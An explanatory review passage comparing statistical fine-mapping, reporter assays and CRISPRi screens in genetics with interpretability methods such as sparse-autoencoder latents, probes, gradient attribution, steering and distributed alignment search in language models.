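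Geneticists use model-X knockoffs to handle both problems. For each candidate, the analyst generates a synthetic copy, the knockoff, without looking at the outcome, so the copy adds no information about it. Swapping any of the candidates with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all candidates and copies unchanged, so each copy has the same correlations with the other candidates as the original does.

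*Identification of putative causal loci in whole-genome sequencing data via knockoff statistics* explains why comparing each variant with its knockoff copy helps with LD. Suppose variant 1 is causal and variant 2 is a non-causal neighbour. Variant 2 and its copy are equally correlated with variant 1, so neither tends to look more strongly associated with the trait. Variant 1 does tend to look more strongly associated than its own copy, which the analyst makes as different from it as the knockoff constraints allow.

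The analyst then fits one model to the originals and copies together and gives each candidate j a score:

W(j) = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|

A candidate with no association of its own is as likely to score below −t as above t. The number of scores below −t is therefore an estimate of the number of false hits above t. The analyst selects every candidate that scores at least τ, the smallest t for which

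(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) ÷ (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the selected candidates.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The outcome was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents, generated knockoffs for them and fitted a logistic regression to 4,096 sentences. At q = 0.1 the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. By the formula, at most 11 latents scored below −0.158.

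Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of these latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest does not follow, because a latent can also miss the threshold for lack of statistical power. If two latents are near-duplicates, each adds little once the other is in the model, and both may miss the threshold even if one matters. A SuSiE credible set would at least report the pair. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative scores as misleading, but irrelevant latents produce negative scores by chance, and the method uses those scores to set the threshold.

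Knockoffs test whether a latent is associated with the label after accounting for the other latents in the analysis. The test uses the review's label and not the model's output, so a latent could be selected even if the model never used it. The analysis also leaves out more than 32,000 less active latents, and a latent may be selected only because it correlates with one of those. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association need not mean causal importance and suggests adding interventions, but did not run any.

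The 10% guarantee is itself doubtful here. It holds if the analyst knows the candidates' distribution, but Enkhbayar substituted a Gaussian (normal) distribution. SAE latents are never negative and are usually exactly zero. The latent with the third-highest score was active on only 5% of inputs. A Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and will often be negative, so exchanging the two visibly changes the data, which violates the condition for the guarantee. The practical effect could be small, since *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to commentators on knockoffs in genetics, describes the method as typically robust to an imperfect model. However, it also discusses a simulation in which Gaussian knockoffs had no power because the variables were almost redundant. Enkhbayar did not test the actual error rate on latents known to be irrelevant.

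Genotypes suit knockoffs much better. *Gene Hunting with Knockoffs for Hidden Markov Models* (2017) generates the copies from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state (roughly the ancestral stretch of DNA at that point) changes occasionally along the chromosome. Geneticists already use such models to infer missing genotypes, and they can check the inferred genotypes against real ones.

*Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies* (Bates, Sesia and colleagues, 2020) uses parents' genetic data to compare each child with synthetic children of the same parents. The comparison relies only on the known rules by which parents' DNA is shuffled and passed on. Because that shuffling is random, an association that remains after the comparison cannot come from a confounder such as ancestry or upbringing.

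Neither latents nor gene expression have such randomization, and gene expression is probably a closer comparison for latents than genotype is. *Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* (2024) applied knockoffs to expression data and reached the conclusion stated in its title. It lists unmeasured confounders and indirect regulation among the difficulties.

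### From association to the effect of an intervention

Even if an analyst had a clean dictionary and had fully dealt with the correlations, the resulting score might still be a poor guide to the effect of editing a latent. Guo and colleagues give an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents with FDFI, an importance score designed to allow for dependence between them. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403 despite changing the activations much less. They picked the example afterwards as an illustration, so it does not show how common such cases are.

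Their general argument compares two quantities. Let H be the activations on a prompt, F(H) the model's output (here, the log-probability of the correct answer) and Δ(H) the change that an intervention makes to the activations. The gradient ∇F(H) gives the slope of the output in every direction. To a first approximation, the average effect of the intervention is

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

which Guo and colleagues call the intervention attribution. A researcher with the model's weights can compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses. The other quantity, ρ, is the effect one would predict from a probe: the probe's coefficient multiplied by the average change in whatever the probe reads.

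Observational data may not determine α at all. Suppose two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 2 and 6. The functions F = 2x₁, F = 2x₁ + 100x₂ and F = 2x₁ − 100x₂ all fit these data, because x₂ is zero on both prompts. Adding (0, 1) to the activations would leave the output unchanged under the first function, raise it by 100 under the second and lower it by 100 under the third. Any correlation, P-value or probe coefficient computed from the two prompts is the same in all three cases.

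The general result has the same form. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, and let ζ be any direction perpendicular to V. Then

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

where x₁ is now one of the observed activations, gives the same output as F on all the observed data. It changes α by ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, the data are compatible with every possible value of α, including both signs. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the effect.

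This applied to nearly all of the edits that Guo and colleagues tested. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and no group had more than 11 prompts, so the observed activations varied in at most ten directions out of thousands. Typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside those directions. The small groups are partly responsible. If activations varied in every direction, enough data could in principle reveal the slope of F. A linear probe could still get it wrong, however, and Guo and colleagues prove that its error has three parts:

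ρ − α = curvature + omitted variables − covariance of edit and gradient

The curvature term, called the Stein residual, arises because a probe fits a straight line to a curved response. If the activation x is −1 or 1 and the output is x³, the fitted line has slope 1, but the slope of x³ at both points is 3.

Omitted-variable bias is the closest analogue of linkage disequilibrium (LD). Suppose two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a coefficient of 1, yet steering the first alone does not change the output. The same error occurs when a probe reads one position in the text and the intervention also changes other positions.

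The covariance term matters for ablation, which makes large edits on some prompts and none on others. Suppose the activation x is 0 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the output is x² ÷ 4. Attribution estimates that setting the activation to zero changes the output by −1 on average, while the probe predicts −½. The probe is right here, since full ablation lowers the output by 1 on one prompt and by 0 on the other. Attribution overestimates the effect because the gradient at 2 is steeper than the average slope between 2 and 0. Attribution is exact only for small changes, so it needs checking against real interventions.

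Guo and colleagues ran that check on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with 11 tasks such as naming capitals, completing analogous word pairs and adding numbers. For FDFI-selected latents, the attribution of a steering edit was typically 3–5% of the probe coefficient. They also steered 380 latents chosen for their large probe coefficients. In all 380 cases, the attribution was closer than the coefficient to the real effect, and the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. Those steering steps were tiny and typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%. At five times a latent's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for most FDFI-selected latents.

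Ablating latents one at a time is a harder test, because the size of the edit is not under the researcher's control.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

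The errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. The probe's score of 17–35% is below the 50% expected from a coin toss, partly because of how it is scored. The probe reads only the last position in the prompt, where many latents are never active. For those latents it predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign whenever the ablation has any effect. Probes that average over all positions mostly avoid this problem. In a follow-up analysis, their sign still differed from the attribution's in 16–54% of cases, and they typically overstated its size several times over.

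The choice of score also affects which latents a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten latents per task by several rules and ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than the sets chosen by class-mean differences in 24 combinations and by FDFI in 23, though the overall difference from FDFI was not statistically clear. Attribution selects for larger effects, so this does not show that its sets explain the behaviour better.

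Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe that predicts from Gemma-2-9B's activations whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to answer falsely and ranked SAE latents in two ways, by alignment with the probe and by the gradient of the model's "True" or "False" answer. Only 12 of the top 100 latents appeared on both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Ablating shared latents flipped 13–27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating an equal number of latents found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. When they ranked the latents on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was narrower, with shared latents flipping 12% of answers and probe-only latents 8.5%.

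### What fine-mapping can contribute

Correlational scores are still useful for shortlisting latents. Tiwari and colleagues found that even the latents that were only on the probe's list had more effect than random ones. They also tried choosing latents by how much each contributed to the probe's reading, which depends on how active the latent is as well as its direction, and can be calculated without the model's gradients. Ablating 16 latents chosen this way flipped 17.6% of answers, against 6.1% for the 16 latents best aligned with the probe.

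Two practices from genetics would improve such shortlists. First, researchers could correct for the number of latents they searched, including those they examined and discarded. Knockoffs could provide this correction if someone first shows that they control the error rate for sparse latents. Second, researchers could report a group of candidates when the data cannot separate them. They would list the latents that are active on the same texts, then ablate each one alone and all of them together.

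A 95% credible set of latents would still give a weaker guarantee than a credible set of variants, because its coverage depends on the dictionary containing the cause, and there is no fixed list to check the dictionary against. Repeating the analysis with more text could show that the associations are stable, but the model may still not use them. Repeating it with SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels is a better test of the candidates. Interventions are needed to test whether the model uses them, and with access to the weights, a first estimate takes only one backward pass per prompt.

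## Testing a part outside its normal setting: reporter assays and steering

Fine-mapping and correlational scores produce lists of candidates. Reporter assays for DNA, and steering or partial patching for neural networks, are quick ways to test whether a candidate can produce the effect at all. Researchers can run these tests on thousands of candidates, but passing doesn't show that the intact system uses the candidate.

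### How a reporter assay works

A massively parallel reporter assay (MPRA) tests thousands of short DNA sequences at once. Siraj, Castro and colleagues, in *Functional dissection of complex and molecular trait variants at single nucleotide resolution*, a preprint from 2024, used these steps:

1. Take the 200 letters of the genome centred on a variant and synthesise them twice, once with each allele.
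2. Attach barcodes, tags of 20 letters that each identify one sequence. Each sequence had a median of 163 barcodes, so no single odd tag could decide the result.
3. Insert each sequence into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) ahead of a reporter gene. The reporter has a minimal promoter, which drives little expression by itself.
4. Transfect cells with the plasmids, which means getting the plasmids inside them. The cells then copy the reporter gene, including its barcode, into RNA.
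5. Count each barcode in the cells' RNA and in the plasmid DNA.

The DNA count corrects for sequences that were more common in the mixture to begin with:

activity = log₂(RNA count ÷ DNA count)

allelic effect = activity with one allele − activity with the other

Suppose the barcodes for one allele appear 3,000 times in the RNA and those for the other allele 2,000 times, and each set appears 1,000 times in the DNA. The first allele drives 1.5 times as much expression, which is an allelic effect of 0.58. The significant effects that Siraj and colleagues found had the same median size.

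The assay avoids confounding by linkage disequilibrium (LD) because the two versions of a sequence differ only at the variant. Any difference in output therefore comes from the variant or from noise.

### Fine-mapped variants and their controls

Siraj and colleagues tested 221,412 variants in five cell lines, derived from blood, liver, brain, colon and lung. The variants came from 95% credible sets from GWAS of 48 traits and from studies of gene expression in 49 tissues. The team also tested about 86,000 control variants: 32,534 matched for location in the genome, 39,708 matched for annotation (the kind of DNA they lie in) and 14,170 "null" controls as a general baseline.

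The allele changed the reporter's output for 28,289 of the fine-mapped variants (12.8%) and 9,498 of the controls (11.0%). An allelic effect in a reporter assay is therefore common and, taken alone, weak evidence that the variant is causal. The two rates are close partly because credible sets contain many non-causal variants near the causal one. Variants with a PIP above 0.9 were 2.1 to 2.3 times as likely as null controls to show an allelic effect.

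To measure accuracy, Siraj and colleagues took 15,911 variants with a PIP above 0.9 for at least one trait and an equal number of matched controls. Precision is the share of variants passing a test that come from the high-PIP group, so guessing would score 0.5. Recall is the share of the high-PIP group that passes. The preprint gives these figures for precision:

| Evidence for the variant | Precision |
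| --- | --- |
| Its sequence drives the reporter | 0.62 |
| The two alleles drive the reporter differently | 0.69 |
| It lies in a known regulatory element in the genome | 0.69 |
| The alleles differ and it lies in a known regulatory element | 0.82–0.83 |

A regulatory element here is a stretch of DNA that is open to regulatory proteins in its normal place and carries chemical marks of activity. Checking whether a variant lies in a mapped element was as precise as the allelic test, and combining the two did better than either alone. Allelic effects outside known elements added almost nothing.

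The combined test has low recall, 0.15 for variants that affect gene expression and 0.20 for variants that affect traits. Siraj and colleagues suggest that the test misses a variant because it acts in a way or a cell type that the assay did not cover, because its effect is too small to detect, or because the fine-mapping was wrong. They estimate that each extra cell type would raise recall by only about 2.5–3.4%. Wrong fine-mapping would also distort the accuracy test, which uses a PIP above 0.9 as a proxy for a known causal variant, because earlier calibration checks found that some such variants are false positives.

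The preprint reports 12,025 variants that pass the combined test. *Functional dissection of complex trait variants at single-nucleotide resolution*, the version published in *Nature* (2026), reports 13,121.

In one case, the reporter assay and fine-mapping supported different variants. Three almost perfectly correlated variants near the gene *DOP1B* form a credible set for its expression in the liver. One has a PIP of 0.8, but its lead over the other two depends on a single person's genotype. All three lie in regulatory elements, but only one, with a PIP of 0.08, changed the reporter's output by itself. Siraj and colleagues consider it a probable cause, together with a neighbouring variant that strengthens its effect, though they do not rule out the variant with the PIP of 0.8.

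They also show that it is easy to find a plausible mechanism for a variant that has no effect. Regulatory proteins recognise short DNA patterns called motifs, and a common explanation for a variant's effect is that it disrupts one. Among high-PIP variants that passed the combined test, 69% disrupted a known motif, but so did 52% of low-PIP variants that lay in regulatory elements and had no allelic effect.

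### What a hit means when causes are rare

The accuracy test used equal numbers of likely causes and controls. In a real search, most candidates are not causal, so a larger share of the assay's hits are false.

Suppose a laboratory tests 2,000 variants, of which 100 are causal. With a recall of 0.20, the combined test finds 20 of the causal variants. A precision of 0.83 on balanced groups implies that about 4.1% of non-causal variants also pass, or about 78 of the 1,900. Of the 98 hits, 20 are causal, so precision falls to about 0.20.

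| Share of candidates that are causal | Combined test | Allelic effect alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

This is the same odds calculation that justifies the strict GWAS threshold. Passing the combined test multiplies the odds that a variant is causal by about 4.9, which is useful, but if few of the candidates are causal, most of those that pass will still not be. The calculation assumes that non-causal neighbours pass as often as the controls did, and they might pass more often if they share a regulatory element with the causal variant.

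The Jackson Laboratory announced in *Scientists sharpen genetic maps to help pinpoint DNA changes* (2026) that the team had resolved about 20% of the regions it studied. "Resolved" seems too strong for many of them. In a credible set of five equally likely variants, passing the combined test raises a variant's chance of being causal from 20% to about 55%, which makes it the obvious variant to test next.

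### Assays closer to the natural setting

A plasmid lacks much of what surrounds a regulatory element in a chromosome, including the usual distance between an enhancer and its gene. Chromosomal DNA also winds around proteins that can block access to it. The reporter still reproduces some natural behaviour. Siraj and colleagues found that allelic effects in the assay correlated at 0.65 with allelic differences in how open the same DNA is inside the genome. Overall activity in the assay correlated with openness in the genome at 0.62 for promoters, but only 0.30 for elements far from a gene's start, such as enhancers.

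Short fragments and minimal promoters may explain part of the gap. Guttman, Krupkin and Ahituv (2026) report in *Massively parallel reporter assays for CYP3A4 enhancer variants alongside their native promoter* that most MPRAs test fragments of 100 to 270 letters, and that 10–50% of the mammalian enhancers tested in earlier work activate only some promoters. They built reporters with the full-length enhancers and native promoter of *CYP3A4*, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down more than half of prescribed drugs. Of 1,214 variants, 451 changed activity significantly, but only 43 changed it by more than 1.4-fold.

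Even this assay required artificial choices. Guttman and colleagues used only the 415 letters of the promoter nearest the gene, because this piece drove more expression than the full promoter and so gave a stronger signal. They also engineered cells to make extra regulatory proteins, because standard cell lines make too little of the proteins the enhancers need. One enhancer became more than 100 times as active when they added the antibiotic rifampin, so a variant in it could look harmless in untreated cells but matter in a patient taking the drug.

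The reporter can also be put into a chromosome. *Functional interrogation of autoimmune disease genetics using CRISPR/Cas9 technologies*, a review, lists plasmids and two kinds of virus as the usual carriers, of which only lentiviruses insert the reporter into the cell's genome. In *Prioritizing disease and trait causal variants at the TNFAIP3 locus*, Ray, de Boer and colleagues (2020) compared plasmids with lentiviruses by testing common variants around TNFAIP3, a gene associated with many autoimmune diseases, using the gene's own promoter. Variant effects were reproducible within each delivery method but not between the two.

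Ray and colleagues did not know which variants were causal, so they checked whether hits tended to be strongly correlated with known disease associations. They estimated what chance would produce by shifting the hit labels along the chromosome, which kept the natural clustering of hits. Neither method's hits were significantly enriched across all variants. Among variants in open DNA, the plasmid hits were enriched 1.44-fold (P = 0.011, uncorrected for the number of assays compared). These results cover one region, and the disagreement between the methods does not show which is more accurate. An inserted reporter is in a chromosome, but not at the element's normal location.

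In both studies, reporter results were more informative when researchers knew that the DNA was active or accessible in its normal location. A reasonable standard is to treat an MPRA hit as evidence of what a sequence can do, and to require separate evidence that it does this in a relevant cell. Siraj and colleagues go further and say that conclusive proof requires editing the genome itself and measuring the result. CRISPR screens come closer to this than reporter assays do, because they silence elements in place.

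Human data can sometimes supply the missing evidence. One variant that lowers HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, damages a binding site in an enhancer that is active in developing red blood cells. The variant reduced reporter activity by only about 29%, while similar mutations in two neighbouring sites reduced it by more than 80%. Siraj and colleagues therefore looked for people with rare mutations in those two sites and their surroundings, and found 39 among 402,990 UK Biobank participants. The odds that their HbA1c was at least one standard deviation lower were 3.8 times those of non-carriers. The reporter assay had predicted which other mutations would matter in people, which is much harder to explain as an artefact of plasmids.

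### Steering as a test of capacity

To steer a network, a researcher replaces an activation h with h + αd, where d is a direction and α sets the size of the change. A positive result is open to the same doubt as a reporter hit, although this comparison is an inference and does not appear in the steering work discussed below.

A reporter assay tests natural DNA in an unnatural setting, since people carry both alleles but not the plasmid. Steering leaves the rest of the network in place but may give it an activation that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. A map of active regulatory elements helps to interpret a reporter hit, and the nearest equivalent for steering is a record of how far the model's activations move along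 d on ordinary inputs.

An engineer who steers a model only to make it answer in French needs no such record, as long as the intervention works. A researcher does need the record to claim, from the same result, that the model normally uses d to choose its language.

Interpretability researchers can also search for the direction that works best, whereas an MPRA of human variants tests sequences that already occur in people. The closest genetic parallel is probably synthetic DNA. The Jackson Laboratory reports that its researchers and their colleagues used a predictive model to design sequences that switch genes on in chosen tissues. If such a sequence works, it shows that cells can respond to it, but nobody would take that as evidence that the human genome contains it. A trained direction is easier to mistake for a discovery about how the network works, because the researcher finds it inside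 the model.

The usual search method is distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from activation patching along a direction v of length 1:

patched activation = b + [(a − b) · v] v

where b is the activation on the original input and a is the activation on another input. The formula copies only the part of a that lies along v and leaves the rest of b alone. DAS adjusts v by gradient descent until the patched model gives the answer that would be right if one fact about the input had changed.

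### The subspace illusion

In 2023, researchers showed that a patch of this kind can succeed through a route the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units that simply returns its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first unit varies with the input but does not influence the output. The second could influence the output but is always zero, and the third carries the signal.

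For an original input of 1 and a patch from an input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching only the first or only the second unit leaves the output at 1. But patching along the direction halfway between those of the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), also changes the output to 5. The difference between the activations along v is 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

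The patch produces exactly the right output without changing the unit that carries the signal. The disconnected first unit contains information about the input, and the patch uses that information to activate the dormant second unit. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that v encodes x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the Mary-and-John example. They trained two directions to carry the information about which name came first, one in the hidden units of an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the other in the residual stream. In the table, a shift of 100% means the patch erased the model's average preference for the right name.

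| What they patched | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

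The third and sixth rows show a check for the illusion. At least three quarters of the MLP's hidden dimensions have no effect on its output, because the layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of v in those dimensions and patched along the remainder. The effect of the MLP direction mostly disappeared, but the effect of the residual-stream direction remained.

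Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that networks spread information across many units, that activations naturally vary in directions later layers ignore, and that a good method should be able to find such structure. They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 because the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues favor measuring the shift in preference because several components share this task, and three components that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer.

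Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along what remains moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the check appears to reject a valid direction.

This objection depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, moves the output all the way to 5. They say that rescaling would strengthen their case, but here it removes the problem. It does not vindicate the check, because the illusory direction then passes as well. With a single output, every direction's remainder points along (0, 2, 1), so the toy network is too small to test the check.

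A better objection is that nothing in the toy network determines which direction is real. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction take the role of the real one. They also describe the illusion as two real signals that cancel. In the example, patching along (1/√2, −1/√2, 0) lowers the output by 4, which exactly cancels the effect of v. If MLPs in real models contained such pairs, v would be half of a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely because their results suggest that almost every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair.

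The dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and is an author of the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). In both accounts, the learned direction has an effect that the layer as a whole does not. Copying the entire MLP activation moved the preference slightly the other way. A researcher can run that comparison without deciding what counts as an illusion.

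### Learned directions that outdo the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general standard. Copying the whole activation from one input to another involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself transmits at that point. They call a learned direction inflated if its effect is larger than the effect of this copying.

The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, at least to a first approximation. Inflation, where a part has a larger effect than the whole, therefore occurs only when the remainder has an opposite effect. For example, if one part has an effect of 8 and the whole has an effect of 4, the remainder must have an effect of −4.

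In the toy network, copying the whole activation raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. The direction with the largest effect, roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), raises it by 8.3. That direction combines the third unit, which carries the signal, with the disconnected and dormant units. A method that favors larger effects will choose it over the third unit alone, whose effect is exactly right.

DAS usually has such a reward. Its standard training objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the target answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has a larger effect than changing the whole input. In a film-review task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way had three times the effect of changing the whole input. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, penalising any departure from the effect of changing the whole input.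 This removed most of the excess across fourteen models, so the excess came mainly from the objective.

At most sites inside the network, directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching. Some had an effect at sites where whole-state patching had no significant effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Researchers had taken such scores as a sign that DAS isolates concepts better. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues present as a success produces a larger shift than its whole-state reference (140.7% against 123.6%), so passing their check does not rule out inflation.

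The reference has limits. If two words in a sentence both carry the sentiment, copying the state at only one of them gives part of the effect. A network may also contain real components that oppose each other, and a direction that isolates one of them would then legitimately have a larger effect than copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude only that a larger effect from a trained direction is not, by itself, stronger evidence.

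The same concern applies to choosing features or directions for steering. Ranking them by effect favours those that exploit such imbalances, while choosing them from activations alone, for example by the difference between class averages, doesn't test whether the model uses them. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe one compromise, a 2026 method called CDAS, which trains a direction so that the patched model's next-token probabilities match those of an ordinary run on the other input. Gradient-based selection is reliable only for small pushes.

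### Activations outside the natural range

A patch can create an unnatural activation even when every number in it is within its normal range. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, a model's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first number of the activation (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues also tested mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and a version of DAS. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

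Many departures are harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which an activation has moved, the computation is unaffected. Others wake units that are silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a case with a mean-difference vector, a common choice for steering, which is the average activation for one class minus the average for another. The natural activations are:

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
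- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). A later unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This unit outputs zero for all four natural activations, but adding the vector to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which it outputs 0.5. This unit alone causes the network to change its answer to A. Adding the same vector to the other B activation also changes the answer to A, but through a different unit, which the network uses for one of the natural A inputs. If we measured only the success rate, we would count both changes as confirmation.

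They also show that an intervention can look safe in one context and change the model's answer in another. They recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far they depart from natural activations. They trained DAS to stay closer to natural activations, which reduced the departure in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. But they warn that a hidden route may still be active even when the departure is smaller.

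Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested that warning by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' answers, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention with the pathways switched off. If an intervention that had succeeded failed this time, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

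An activation's distance from its natural neighbours was a poor indicator of whether it had succeeded through a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", activations that succeeded this way were usually closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the normal pathway. This may be because a small shift in the activation is enough to open the planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal one often takes a larger shift.

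DAS readily found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in the largest model. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5% and reduced the success rate only modestly.

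Their own detector keeps units downstream of the intervention within the range they show in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual units out of range, but often failed when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

Tests on planted pathways can establish what is possible but not how often it happens, so Liu and Chen also ran the detector on unmodified models, including tests that added up to five times the mean-difference vector. At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. The exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred DAS from using the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement then showed the warning sign, but they could not confirm the cause without a planted pathway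 to switch off. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring because, on planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that pushed single units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unnatural combinations.

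## CRISPR screens that silence DNA in place

A reporter assay shows what a piece of DNA can do. To test whether a cell relies on that DNA, geneticists silence it with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) and measure which genes change expression. One experiment can silence thousands of regulatory elements. The screen also helps identify the gene that an element acts on, which a reporter assay cannot do because the experimenter supplies the gene.

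These screens use a disabled form of Cas9, a bacterial protein that normally cuts DNA. The disabled form still binds DNA, and a repressor attached to it packs the surrounding DNA into an inactive form. A guide RNA, a short molecule that matches a chosen DNA sequence, directs the protein to its target. Each guide silences a window of about 1,000 to 2,000 DNA letters.

### The steps of a screen

Gasperini, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *A Genome-wide Framework for Mapping Gene Regulation via Cellular Genetic Screens*, ran a pilot and then a larger screen in K562, the leukaemia cell line that supplied the CRISPR data Gschwind and colleagues pooled. The larger screen had six steps:

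1. Choose the elements. The team picked 5,779 candidate enhancers, all stretches of open DNA outside genes.
2. Design the guides. Each candidate got two. The team added guides for 381 promoters as positive controls and 50 pairs of "non-targeting" guides, which match nothing in the genome or only a stretch without genes.
3. Deliver them. Viruses carried the guides into the cells at a high dose, so each cell received a random combination, with a median of 28 guides.
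4. Read each cell. Sequencing the RNA of 207,324 single cells revealed both the genes each cell was expressing and the guides it had received.
5. Test element-gene pairs. For each element, compare the cells that have a guide for it (a median of 915) with the cells that do not, and look for reduced expression of any gene within a million letters. This gave 78,776 pairs to test.
6. Correct for the number of tests.

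Gasperini and colleagues put about 28 guides in each cell. With one guide per cell, they would have needed 5.8 million cells for the same statistical power. The other guides in a cell add noise but little bias, because chance decides which guides end up together. Random delivery also avoids the main difficulty of a GWAS, where neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, because guides for neighbouring elements are no more likely than other guides to share a cell. To check whether having many guides in a cell weakened the silencing, they repeated the pilot with about one guide per cell. Promoter silencing was only about 6% weaker in the cells with many guides.

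With so many tests, a screen needs a stricter cut-off than P = 0.05, just as a GWAS does. The standard correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the m P-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest rank for which

P(k) ≤ q × k ÷ m

and q is the target false discovery rate. With q at 10%, 664 hits among 78,776 tests correspond to a cut-off of about 0.0008.

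The procedure works only if the P-values are right, and formulas for single-cell data often produce P-values that are too small. Gasperini and colleagues therefore compared each result with those from non-targeting guides. If one in a thousand non-targeting tests is at least as extreme as a given result, that result's empirical P-value is 0.001, whatever the formula gives.

The larger screen found 664 element-gene pairs involving 600 of the candidates, or about 10%. Including the pilot, the team tested 5,920 candidates in 254,974 cells. They classed 470 pairs as high-confidence because the effect appeared in both experiments or with each of the two guides separately. In a third of these pairs, at least one other expressed gene was closer to the element than the gene it affected.

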